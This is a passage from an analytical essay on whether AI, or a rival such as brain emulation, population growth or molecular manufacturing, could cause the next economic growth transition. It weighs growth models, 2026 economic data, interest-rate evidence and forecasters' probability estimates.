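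Even a lasting acceleration might not show up in economic growth. AI could become extremely good at optimising algorithms, where answers are easy to check, while improving more slowly at work that requires physical skill or data that nobody has collected. Its research ability would then improve faster than its usefulness to the wider economy. So the 9% and 15% are a useful measure of the research loop in AI companies, but a poor guide to when machines could do most of the work in the rest of the economy.

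### A substitute for labour, from any source

In all these models, growth accelerates because the economy can accumulate a substitute for human labour. The equations include capital and technology, but no term in them has to represent AI. Aghion and colleagues show this especially clearly in a version of their research model where ordinary capital easily replaces researchers, and growth explodes without any further automation. Another way to multiply workers quickly would have a similar effect if those workers were as productive for their cost.

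The models therefore support the claim that AI would be sufficient for a transition under certain conditions better than they support the claim that only AI could cause one. The conditions include enough saving, machines that produce enough for their price, and few tasks that limit output from the rest. AI would then be what Mackie calls an inus condition: insufficient by itself, but a necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient, though not necessary, for a transition.

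In these models, if no substitute for labour appeared, long-run technology growth would depend on how fast the number of human researchers grew. With a return of 1/3, a research workforce growing by 1% a year could sustain technology growth of only 0.33% a year, and one that stopped growing could not sustain any. So if the models are right and AI is the only available substitute, the transition would not happen without it.

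A forecaster can use these models to estimate how likely a growth transition would be if AI could do nearly all human work at an affordable price. On that assumption, I think growth of around 10% a year is much easier to defend than 30%, which would require either exceptionally productive machines or a strong feedback loop between AI and research.

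## Other possible causes of the next transition

If human labour is what limits growth, something other than AI might remove the limit. Erdil put the chance that AI would cause the next transition at about 65%, given that one occurs within the next century or so. He explained the figure in *Phase Transitions and AGI*, an essay he entered in the *AI Progress Essay Contest* on the forecasting site Metaculus. The contest closed in April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his figure doesn't account for the systems that most people now think of as AI.

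### How Erdil reached 65%

Erdil argued mainly by elimination. He found it hard to imagine a plausible way for any other foreseeable technology to cause a transition. He also thought the sector that caused it should already be growing fast and have some way to keep growing until it took over the rest of the economy, and he saw AI research as the only serious contender. He went no higher than 65% because the cause might be something nobody can see yet. In 1400, industry was not growing especially fast, and nobody could have identified it as the cause of the next transition.

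A sector's fast growth is weak evidence that it will cause the next transition, since most fast-growing sectors slow down while they are still small. The mechanism behind the growth matters more. If a sector made up 0.1% of world output and grew by 30% a year while everything else grew by 3%, after 25 years it would make up a quarter of output, and world growth would be almost 10%. Solar panels and video games would stall long before reaching that share, because people want only so much electricity or entertainment. AI could keep growing by taking over the work of other sectors, which is a good reason to treat it differently.

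Erdil's explanation of the other 35% is less satisfactory. He mentions only technologies that nobody can foresee yet. That leaves no probability for brain emulation, which people already foresee, or for a transition with several causes and no main one, as the Industrial Revolution may have been.

### Is a missing rival evidence?

Failing to think of a rival is evidence against rivals only if a real one would probably have come to mind. Let p be the probability that AI is the cause before anyone looks for alternatives, and let m be the chance that a real rival would go unnoticed. If the search finds nothing,

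probability that AI is the cause = p / (p + (1 − p) × m)

Suppose p is 50%. If forecasters would miss a real rival half the time, finding none raises the probability to 67%, close to Erdil's figure. The probability rises to only 53% if they would miss it nine times in ten, and to 91% if they would miss it one time in ten.

Erdil's example of 1400 suggests that m is close to one, but foreseeing the industrial transition from that date was harder than the forecast Erdil was making. He dates the transition to more than two centuries after 1400, and he was forecasting only one century ahead. An observer in 1700 could at least have seen a steam pump. However, Erdil measures growth modes in doublings of output, and by that measure his example is too easy a test. A century at today's pace is five doublings, which took about 4,500 years in the farming period, so a comparable observer would have had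 to foresee the steam engine from about the time of the first pyramids.

Calendar time is probably the better guide, because new technologies take decades to spread. Anything that multiplies world growth by 2045 almost certainly exists in some form today, whereas something that does so in 2120 may not. So m should be small for an early transition and large for a late one. AI's share of the probability should also fall with time because, if AI has not raised growth by 2080, something is probably stopping it.

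Forecasters today also know more about what the next cause would have to do. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson ruled out candidates by the size of the sector they would improve. Farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up a small percentage of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one of them would not change overall growth much. Labour was the exception, as in his earlier essay, because most income goes to workers. If he is right, a cause nobody has foreseen would have to replace workers or greatly increase what they can do. Most things that could do this are some kind of AI, which is a better argument for AI than being unable to think of anything else.

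One can expect a transition without naming a technology. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson argued that human impatience limits returns in today's slow mode of growth, while in a fast mode only the world's wealth would limit investment. He expected the shift to the fast mode in about 150 years.

### What Smith, Malthus and Ricardo expected

The economists who lived through the start of the Industrial Revolution did not foresee where it would lead. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, the year Watt's first commercial engines began work. He explained growth by the division of labour and the size of markets, and his best-known remark about steam engines is about a boy who tied a string to a valve so that he could play. Smith also wrote that England had been prospering for over two hundred years, which he thought was about as long as prosperity usually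 lasts.

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population would keep straining the food supply and hold wages down. In 1817 David Ricardo expected farmers to move onto worse and worse land until rents had absorbed the profits that paid for investment. He thought better machinery and imported grain could delay this, but he did not expect growth to speed up and stay fast.

Malthus and Ricardo were right that land had limited growth, but they missed that coal was already loosening the limit. Their mistake suggests that we could correctly identify labour as today's limit and still not know what will remove it.

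William Stanley Jevons made a different mistake in 1865. He recognised how much British growth owed to coal and feared that growth would end as coal became expensive. He considered the possible substitutes, including petroleum, and rejected them. This argument by elimination, made by a first-rate economist, failed partly because of petroleum. Some of Erdil's 35% therefore belongs to technologies that forecasters know about and have wrongly dismissed.

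Hanson's expectation that copied brains would come before AI software is a more recent example. The other routes to machine intelligence that he described in 2008 were faster hardware and Cyc, a database of common-sense facts entered mostly by hand. He did not mention neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, which led to today's leading systems. His argument about what kind of machine would matter was good, but in less than twenty years it became clear that he had guessed wrong about how people would first build it.

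These are a few famous cases, and a list of successful predictions might look better. But the famous cases still make it hard to believe that m is as low as one in ten for a transition late this century.

### Copying the brain

Whole brain emulation is the strongest of the named alternatives to AI. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by reproducing the internal causes of its behaviour at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

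Emulations could clearly multiply growth if they worked, because companies could copy them. Hanson suggested that the first might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. He thought that making workers as fast as the economy needed them could by itself double or quadruple growth. Falling computer prices would then make each new worker cheaper, and a larger computer industry would make those prices fall faster.

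Whole-brain emulations are probably a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. No one has yet recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. There has been more progress in mapping brains, where the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

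Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is more optimistic, predicting the first human brain emulation "likely in the next few decades". It describes a way to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 a neuron. At that price, a human map would cost about $120 billion, though human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

An emulation also needs more than a map of the brain's connections. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly and connected it to a simulated body, and it aims to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. The brain model came from earlier academic work. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) explains that the model takes from the map only which neurons connect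 and how many contacts they share. The researchers predicted the type of each synapse with another model and gave every neuron the same firing threshold, because they could not measure each one. After a new fly map prompted more demonstrations, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

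Emulation is therefore a weak alternative to AI as the cause of a transition in the next twenty years, but a serious one for a transition near the end of the century. Whether it counts as AI depends partly on definitions. Hanson treated it as a way to build machine intelligence, and an emulated brain that could do most mental work would meet the usual ability-based definitions of AGI. But it is better to count it separately, because progress in neuroscience and progress in machine learning are different kinds of evidence. Anyone who does count it as AI should add its probability to AI's and say so.

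### More people, or more capable ones

Faster population growth could in principle restart the old loop from output to people to ideas. The difficulty is the speed required. Suppose the population grows at a rate n, capital earns a third of income, and technology grows a third as fast as the number of researchers, as in the economy-wide estimate by Bloom and his co-authors. In the long run,

output growth = n + (n/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5n

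Output growth of 10% a year would require the population to grow by 6.7% a year. Each generation would have to be about five times as large as the one before, with roughly ten surviving children per woman. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, and even a permanent return to that rate would support output growth of only about 3%. Population growth is now about 1% and falling. Davidson thinks slower growth in the number of researchers makes stagnation highly plausible.

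Genetic enhancement would make each person more productive, and the same formula applies if n is the yearly growth in that productivity, at both ordinary work and research. For growth of 10% a year, each generation would have to be five times as productive as the one before. A single improvement that doubled everyone's productivity would eventually raise output 2.8-fold. If that rise took fifty years, it would add about two percentage points to annual growth over that period.

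Because the formula uses averages, it might understate the effect of enhancement if enhancement produced many people as good as today's best scientists. But children take twenty years or more to grow up. Even if parents could choose such genes today, the first of these scientists would not start work until the late 2040s, and AI could improve in the meantime.

### Cheap energy and cheap machines

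Nuclear power is the best-known example of an energy source that disappointed its supporters. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity too cheap to meter. Nuclear plants now supply less than a tenth of the world's electricity.

Growth would probably not have changed much even if Strauss had been right. Suppose energy takes 5% of spending, its price falls by 90%, and people use enough more of it to keep its share at 5%. Output would then rise by about 12%, which, spread over twenty years, adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth.

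Coal was an energy source and may have helped cause a transition, but it mattered because it eased the shortage of land, which was then the main limit on output. An economist who applied Hanson's test in 1700 would have looked for a substitute for land, and coal was one. Energy is not as central to output today as land was then, although AI-driven growth might need a great deal of it.

Molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble products almost atom by atom, is harder to dismiss. Hanson argued that it would only cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which he put at under 10% of American output. That conclusion seems hasty, because if the machines could also build houses, roads and copies of themselves, they might make every kind of capital cheap. If the world ended up with a hundred times as much capital and the same number of workers, output would rise 4.6-fold, with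 capital's share of income at a third. Over twenty years, that would add about eight percentage points to annual growth.

That would look like a growth transition for two decades, then fade as the economy ran out of people to use all the machines. For the growth to last, the machines would have to run themselves, which would require AI. Nobody has built anything close to such a system, so there is little basis for predicting when one might arrive.

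### Reform and catch-up growth

Erdil gave about a 15% chance that world growth would average more than 6% a year without a transition. He thought such growth would require sweeping reforms by major governments or an unprecedented boom across most of the developing world. He treated sustained growth above 10% as roughly equivalent to a transition.

Catch-up growth would probably not close that gap. Suppose developing countries produce 60% of world output and grow by 9% a year, while rich countries grow by 2%. World growth is then 6.2%. If incomes in rich countries are initially four times as high, developing countries catch up in about 21 years and the boom ends.

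Reform in the richest countries would have to raise growth far more than it has before. Davidson notes that American output per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, a period of major changes in law, education and the size of government. Even if better institutions helped to start English productivity growth around 1600, that growth was slow. Reform could plausibly help to make a transition possible, or affect which country leads it, but it is much less likely to produce 10% growth alone.

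### When AI helps a rival

AI can help bring about the other technologies that might cause the next transition. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a single mouse brain would require $7–21 billion worth of checking by people and could take 17 years. That estimate is already out of date, largely because of AI tools that trace neurons. If brain emulations started a transition in 2070, but would not have arrived until 2110 without such tools, then AI would have helped cause a transition by 2070, even if it did little other work.

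Few people who say that AI will transform the economy have this in mind, so forecasters should say which kind of AI they mean. An AI that traced neurons for human scientists would be one of many tools, along with better microscopes, but an AI that worked out how to build an emulation with little human help would deserve most of the credit. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI already covers something close to the second case.

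AI might also speed up growth before anyone builds AGI. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes a "turbocharged economy" in which AI systems take on increasingly large tasks and raise growth across many sectors, while research still needs people and rapid AI self-improvement comes later. AI could then cause the next transition without AGI. Erdil's 65% is ambiguous on this distinction because he applies it to both transformative AI and AGI.

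### A boom that produces AGI

If something other than AGI starts the transition, AGI will probably follow soon. Erdil thought that even a tenfold rise in the growth rate would bring AGI much closer. Suppose AGI needs a fixed total amount of research spending, which would take 50 years to accumulate if spending grew by 3% a year. If the economy and research spending grew by 30% a year instead, reaching that total would take about 13 years. A total that would take 100 years to reach at 3% growth would take under 20 years at 30%.

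Money might not be the main obstacle to AGI. If AGI depends on slow experiments or a rare insight, the wait for it would shrink less. Governments could also ban it. But the calculation supports Erdil's view that AGI would accompany almost any transition, so its presence is weak evidence about the cause. If AGI appears within twenty years of every transition that AI causes and 90% of those that it does not, learning only that AGI had appeared would raise Erdil's probability that AI caused the transition from 65% to 67%.

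The gap between AGI's arrival and growth reaching 10% would be more informative. According to Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest*, Erdil estimated in another essay for the same contest that a radical transformation of the economy would take only about three months once advanced AI was in widespread use. An AGI that arrived ten years after growth had reached 10% could not have caused that rise, though it might well cause the next one. If emulations took growth to 10% and AGI then took it to 50%, later historians might see a single transition and credit AI with all of it. A forecaster can avoid this by naming a growth rate in advance and asking what caused the world to reach it.

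A rival can start such a boom only if whatever holds AI back does not also hold back the rival. Another contestant, steven0461, considered worlds with no transformative AI by 2050. The most likely explanation, at 21%, was that AI needed far more computing power than expected, followed by regulators or others coordinating to prevent or delay it, at 16%, and a catastrophe, at 14%. Emulation or some unknown technology would have its best chance if AI simply proved difficult. A catastrophe would probably stop the rivals too, and governments that had held back AI would have similar reasons to hold back emulations.

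## What current economic data and markets show

World output shows no sign of a growth transition yet. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, and by 3.4% in 2027 (The Korea Times, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). The curve Roodman fitted to past data implies growth of almost 9% by now. War in the Middle East has raised oil prices and slowed growth this year, but even the 2027 forecast, which assumes that shipments recover, is slightly below the 2025 rate.

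American growth looks more dramatic in quarterly figures. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, after 2.2% in the second quarter and 0.2% at the end of 2025 (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The government's first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%, and the 0.9-point revision is larger than most estimates of what AI adds to growth in a year. The IMF expected growth of 2.3% for 2026 as a whole.

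The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that productivity (output per hour worked) in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. That is good by recent standards but far from a severalfold rise.

Ordinary growth today is only weak evidence against a transition in the 2040s, because the earlier transitions gave little warning. But current data can still show how much AI is adding to growth and through which channels.

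### How much AI investment adds to American growth

Estimates of AI's contribution range from about a third of recent American growth to less than nothing, mostly because of how analysts treat imported chips. Statisticians calculate gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output, as

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP because the other items already include goods made abroad. Suppose a company spends $100 million on an American data centre, including $70 million for chips from Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $70 million, and American GDP rises by $30 million. An analyst needs both figures, because investment alone overstates the effect and imports alone would make the data centre appear to shrink the economy.

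The Russian newspaper Kommersant makes the second mistake in *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). It cites analysts who calculated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter, and infers that AI investment is holding the economy back. But if companies had not bought the equipment, both imports and investment would have been lower. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

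If AI investment and the related imports each amount to 1.5 percentage points of growth, AI investment accounts for 35% of the 4.3% growth rate before subtracting imports and none of it after. This calculation is rough because the two sources count slightly different goods and some of the software is unrelated to AI. It also leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which mostly adds to American output, so the true share after subtracting imports is probably a little above zero.

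Even a correct sum would not show what AI investment caused, because that depends on what people would have spent without it. Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) says that data centres crowded out home building. *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Boston 25 News, 2026), an Associated Press story on the same figures, attributes the fall to high mortgage rates and notes that housing investment has fallen in six of the last seven quarters.

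Both could be right, because heavy spending on data centres can push up interest rates. But housing investment is about 4% of American output, so its fall took only about 0.13 points off growth. The displaced spending would be larger than this fall if housing investment would otherwise have grown.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate how much the data-centre boom has raised GDP. He compares the actual economy with a simulated one that has no boom, and finds that the boom by itself has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because companies import most of the equipment. Including the rise in share prices that came with it brings the total to about 0.6%, because shareholders feel richer and spend more. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026) reports that the main American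 share index has almost doubled in three years. Furman warns that his estimates come from one model and are "not the definitive truth".

His percentages measure the level of output, not its growth rate. Capital Economics, a consultancy also cited by CBS News, estimates that AI investment added roughly 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 and will add about the same in 2026. Two such years would raise output by about 0.6%, twice Furman's figure for the investment alone.

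| Method | What AI adds to the American economy |
|---|---|
| Investment in AI equipment and software, ignoring imports | about 1.5 points of the 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026 |
| The same investment minus AI-related imports | about zero |
| Capital Economics, AI investment | about 0.3 points of growth in 2025 |
| Federal Reserve model, investment alone | output about 0.3% higher in total |
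| Federal Reserve model, investment and share prices | output about 0.6% higher in total |

(CBS News gives a much larger figure, that AI-related spending was roughly 20% of American GDP over a year. It must be a slip, perhaps for 20% of GDP growth. The $800 billion that the largest data-centre companies expect to spend in 2026 is about 2.5% of GDP.)

The argument over imports matters much less for world output, because one country's imports are another's exports. The chips that statisticians subtract from American GDP are counted in Taiwan's. Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026) reports that the IMF forecasts 10.7% growth in Taiwan in 2026. Taiwan produces about 1% of world output, so that growth would add only about 0.1 percentage points to world growth.

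### Building AI and using it

An investment boom adds to growth only while investment is rising. Capital Economics expects the largest data-centre companies to double their spending to $800 billion in 2026 and raise it to $1 trillion in 2027. World output is about $120 trillion, so this year's increase of $400 billion adds about 0.3 percentage points to world growth, ignoring knock-on effects and assuming it displaces no other spending. Next year's increase of $200 billion would add under 0.2 points. If spending then stayed at $1 trillion a year, it would add nothing more to growth. To raise world growth from 3% to 10% through construction alone, spending would have to rise by more than $8 trillion every year.

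Growth of this kind can also reverse. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) describes an IMF scenario in which companies cut AI investment sharply because profits or productivity gains disappoint. World output is then 1.1% lower by 2028, and US output 1.8% lower.

AI could cause a lasting transition only through how people and companies use it once the data centres exist, and so far the measured gains from use are small. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Federal Reserve economists done mostly in June 2026, found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

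CBS News reports that companies investing in AI are still waiting for most of the profits and productivity gains they expect. An economist at Capital Economics estimates that major AI companies would need about $2 trillion of revenue by the early 2030s to justify continued investment at the current scale, and thinks they are very unlikely to reach it. But profits are an imperfect measure of AI's usefulness, because if AI companies have to compete on price, their customers may get most of the benefit.

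*IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (中国证券报, 2026) reports the IMF's observation that some studies find large efficiency gains from AI in specific kinds of work, but that the effect in economy-wide data is limited. A likely reason is weak links, the slow steps that limit a whole process. Faster coding, for instance, does little to speed up a software release if people still have to decide what to build, test it and get it approved.

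The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that American productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. Even if AI caused the entire difference, it would be adding only 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. Its contribution is probably much smaller, because the period began almost three years before ChatGPT, and Carollo and colleagues think the improvement comes mostly from factors that predate generative AI. Furman sees early signs of an AI effect on productivity, but calls them debatable and not large.

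The IMF's optimistic scenario is also modest. It assumes more AI investment and larger, earlier productivity gains than the main forecast, but world output is only 0.6% higher by 2029, according to China Securities Journal (中国证券报). That is about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. Mainstream economists' optimistic case is therefore far from a growth transition, though a forecast is not evidence of a limit on growth.

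Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, notes that people already speak of an AI "productivity paradox", as they once did of computers. By this comparison, AI could still have a larger effect later, as Crafts found that steam did.

### What interest rates should do

Investors have reasons to form a view about a transition before it reaches the growth statistics, and long-term interest rates are one place to look for that view. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish set out the argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. In the standard formula,

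real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption per person

The real rate is the interest rate after inflation, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% a year and θ is one, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Chow and his co-authors also examined surveys of expectations in many countries and found that higher expected growth raises long-term real rates.

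If investors were sure that consumption would grow by 2% a year for ten years and then by 10% a year for twenty, the real interest rate on a thirty-year bond should be about 8.3%, compared with 3% if they expected 2% growth throughout.

A moderate chance of a transition is much harder to detect. Suppose investors give this fast path a probability of 20%. Consumption rises about 9-fold over thirty years on the fast path and 1.8-fold on the slow one. A bond that pays $1 at the end is worth less to people who are nine times as rich, so its value today depends on

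0.2 × (1/9.0) + 0.8 × (1/1.8) = 0.46

That implies a real rate of 3.6%, only 0.6 percentage points higher than if investors saw no chance of a transition. Government borrowing or a change in central-bank policy could easily move rates by that much. Low real rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth within a few decades, but they provide little evidence that investors have ruled it out.

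High interest rates would also be ambiguous. Chow and his co-authors expect rates to rise whether people believe AI will bring rapid growth or kill everyone, because either belief gives them less reason to save. Bond yields did rise in 2026, but Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) links the rise to government deficits and debt, and inflation has also been high. To learn anything about expected growth from yields, an analyst would have to remove the effect of inflation, for instance by using bonds whose payments rise with prices, and then allow for the extra debt.

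In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for a more direct link to AI by measuring how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth, long-term yields should have risen. Instead, they fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. Yields on inflation-linked government bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation does not explain the drop.

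Using a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi interpret the fall as a sign that investors expected less growth or thought an extreme outcome (human extinction or near-unlimited plenty) was less likely. Another possibility is that workers who fear for their jobs save more, which lowers rates even if the economy will grow faster. The study has a limited number of releases over two years, and other news in the weeks after each one may also have affected rates. Investors may also have expected better models than the ones released. The study is evidence that markets did not treat those releases as steps towards explosive growth, but it covers systems much weaker than today's.

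High share prices are consistent with this, because investors can expect a few AI companies to take a larger share of profits while the economy grows at its usual pace.

### Telling a cause from a marker

If growth rises, people will credit AI almost regardless of the real cause, because AI will be everywhere by then. Certain measurements taken along the way would make it easier to check whether AI was the cause.

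One relevant measure is the AI sector's share of output. If the economy grew 10% in a year while AI services made up 2% of it and were doubling annually, they would directly account for only two percentage points of that growth. Carollo and colleagues find that firms producing AI models already make up a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output, but that industry is a small part of the economy. A low share would not fully settle whether AI was driving growth, because AI could do an enormous amount of work for very little money, and statisticians would attribute the gains from a better robot designed by AI to the robot industry.

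Labour's share of income is closer to the mechanism in the growth models. If AI freed the economy from its dependence on workers, their share of output should fall, much as land became less important in England after 1760. In the third quarter of 2026, labour's share in American business was 53.0%, which The Tribune reports as the lowest since the series began in 1947. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* had already announced a lower figure, which the bureau has presumably since revised upwards. A record in a single quarter means little when revisions are as large as the changes being measured.

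The low share also has explanations that do not involve AI. Labour's share falls whenever businesses raise prices faster than their labour costs per unit of output rise. Those costs rose by 2.4% over the year, while consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October, partly because of oil. A more convincing sign of AI's effect would be a fall of ten or twenty points over a decade, concentrated in the industries that had handed most work to AI. But if people kept doing a few essential jobs that machines could not, those jobs could become so well paid that labour's share held steady for a while, even as AI took over everything else.

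A better measure for this purpose would count the labour needed along AI's whole supply chain. An AI company may employ few people for its revenue, but its services also depend on people who design chips, run chip factories, build data centres and operate power stations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $100 of AI services includes $15 of wages at the AI company, $5 at the data centre, $10 among chip makers and their suppliers, and $10 in construction and power. Labour's share is then 40%, compared with 15% if only the AI company's own wages are counted.

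That share matters because it limits how fast an economy built on AI could grow. If labour is the only input that people cannot make more of, then in the standard model

long-run growth of output per worker = technology growth / labour's share

With technology improving by 1% a year, a labour share of 53% supports growth of 1.9%, a share of 40% supports 2.5%, and a share of 10% supports 10%. So AI could become most of the economy without causing a transition if its supply chain still needed many workers. There seems to be no thorough estimate of this labour share or how it is changing. Estimating it would not require guesses about future AI, and separate researchers could study chip factories, construction and electricity, then combine their results.

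The last check is where growth speeds up first. Growth is now fastest where people build the hardware. Taiwan and South Korea supply almost two-thirds of the additional trade in computing equipment, according to Business Standard, while the United States and China buy most of it. If using AI were causing a transition, growth should also rise in the places that use AI most, including those that make no chips, and only after they adopt it.

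Comparing heavy and light users of AI would be misleading, because successful firms can afford to try new tools. Researchers would need something that made AI useful in some places earlier than in others for reasons unrelated to growth. The study of European coalfields used ancient rock in this way. Language might work for AI, since models worked well in English before they worked well in many smaller languages. Researchers would also have to check that early users were not just taking customers from everyone else. If growth sped up just as much in industries with plenty of cheap computing but little AI, cheap computing would be the better explanation.

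## Probabilities that forecasters and economists have given

Erdil's 65% is the probability that AI is the cause, given that a transition happens. Most forecasters have instead estimated when advanced AI will arrive, how likely very fast growth is once it does, or how likely both are by some date. Estimates that seem to conflict are often estimates of different things.

### Even odds of explosive growth

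In 2023 Erdil returned to the subject with Tamay Besiroglu, a colleague at the research organisation Epoch AI. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, they give about even odds that widespread automation, followed by explosive growth, will happen by the end of the century. They measure the 30% threshold against the highest output of any previous year, so a quick recovery from a crash does not qualify.

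At the end of the paper, they say that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which means 33% to 66% on their scale. This is consistent with even odds overall only if AGI is very likely. If the conditional probability is 66%, the chance of AGI by 2100 must be 76% for the overall odds to be even. If it is 50%, AGI by 2100 must be certain. The paper does not argue for any date for AGI, so its arguments support only the conditional probability.

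They also rate nine objections by how likely each is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% |
| Automation happens too slowly | 10–33% |
| AI systems do not reliably do what people want | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research becomes too difficult | 1–10% |
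| Customers insist on human work | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Physics sets a limit | 1–10% |

Suppose each of the first five objections has a 20% chance of preventing explosive growth and each of the other four has a 5% chance. If they were independent, the chance that none of the nine would prevent it would be 0.8⁵ × 0.95⁴, or 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are not independent. For example, if intelligence proves very useful for getting around obstacles, most of the objections fail together. In the extreme case, where the weaker objections hold only if all of the stronger ones do, the chance of explosive growth would be 80%. Their estimate of even odds is a judgment between these two limits.

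Only one of the ratings starts from a historical frequency. Since the farming period, growth has sped up roughly thirtyfold, or 1.5 factors of ten, and met one new bottleneck, slow population growth. A rule for estimating the chance of rare events then gives

chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold = 1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%

They gave shortages a lower probability, partly because energy limits are still distant and people could build on about a hundred times as much land as they do now.

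Their evidence on regulation is weaker. They point out that England banned machinery exports during the Industrial Revolution and failed to stop the machines from spreading. But England was trying to keep the machines for itself, which is a different problem from persuading countries not to use them.

Some of the objections would rule out explosive growth but not a growth transition. Erdil and Besiroglu note that a 10,000-fold rise in output spread over 80 years would not be explosive. Growth would still average 12% a year, about four times the present rate. Their odds of a transition, as opposed to explosive growth, should therefore be higher than even.

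### Estimates from Open Philanthropy

Davidson wrote his 2021 report partly to check a forecast by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. She defined transformative AI as AI that drives world growth to roughly 20–30% a year, and gave it about a 50% chance by 2050 and an 80% chance by 2100. Her figures are therefore probabilities that AI will cause a growth transition by each date.

Davidson concluded that economics gives no good reason to rule out explosive growth by 2100, and that it is plausible but far from certain. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively put the probability at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. The chance of explosive growth from AI then can't exceed 30%, even if such AI is certain to arrive. Cotra's slightly lower growth threshold explains little of the gap between his 30% and her 80%.

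### What Erdil and Besiroglu have said since

By 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu had left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Besiroglu said that explosive growth would follow once AI could flexibly replace workers. A chip that costs about $30,000 may do as much computing as a human brain. If it ran software as good as the brain's, it could earn $50,000 to $100,000 a year at current wages. From this he inferred that the economy might double in about a year. Growth would probably be slower than that, because wages would fall as companies added more AI workers, and the chips would need power, buildings and often robot bodies.

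Erdil still thought regulation was the strongest objection. He said it was not unreasonable to put the chance of global rules preventing explosive growth at 10% to 20%. Neither man gave a new overall probability in that discussion, but both sounded more confident than they had in 2023.

Erdil and Besiroglu were more cautious about dates. Erdil expected AI to be able to do all remote work around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about 20% sooner. But in a 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, Erdil put almost the same ability about 30 years away, or around 2055. His two answers, given in the same year, differ by ten years, which suggests that neither date is precise.

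In the same podcast, Erdil gave a median of about 35 years until growth exceeds 5% for a couple of years in a row. His colleague Matthew Barnett gave 10 to 15 years. Barnett was also 70–80% sure that AI as good as people at everything, and cheap enough to run, would raise growth above 30% a year.

### Surveys of economists and AI experts

Economists have usually expected growth to continue at about its present rate. In an earlier survey that Davidson found, every expert was at least 90% sure that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100, and their mean estimate was 2.1%. But the experts saw growth data only for the twentieth century, and the survey included no mention of advanced AI and no questions about unlikely outcomes.

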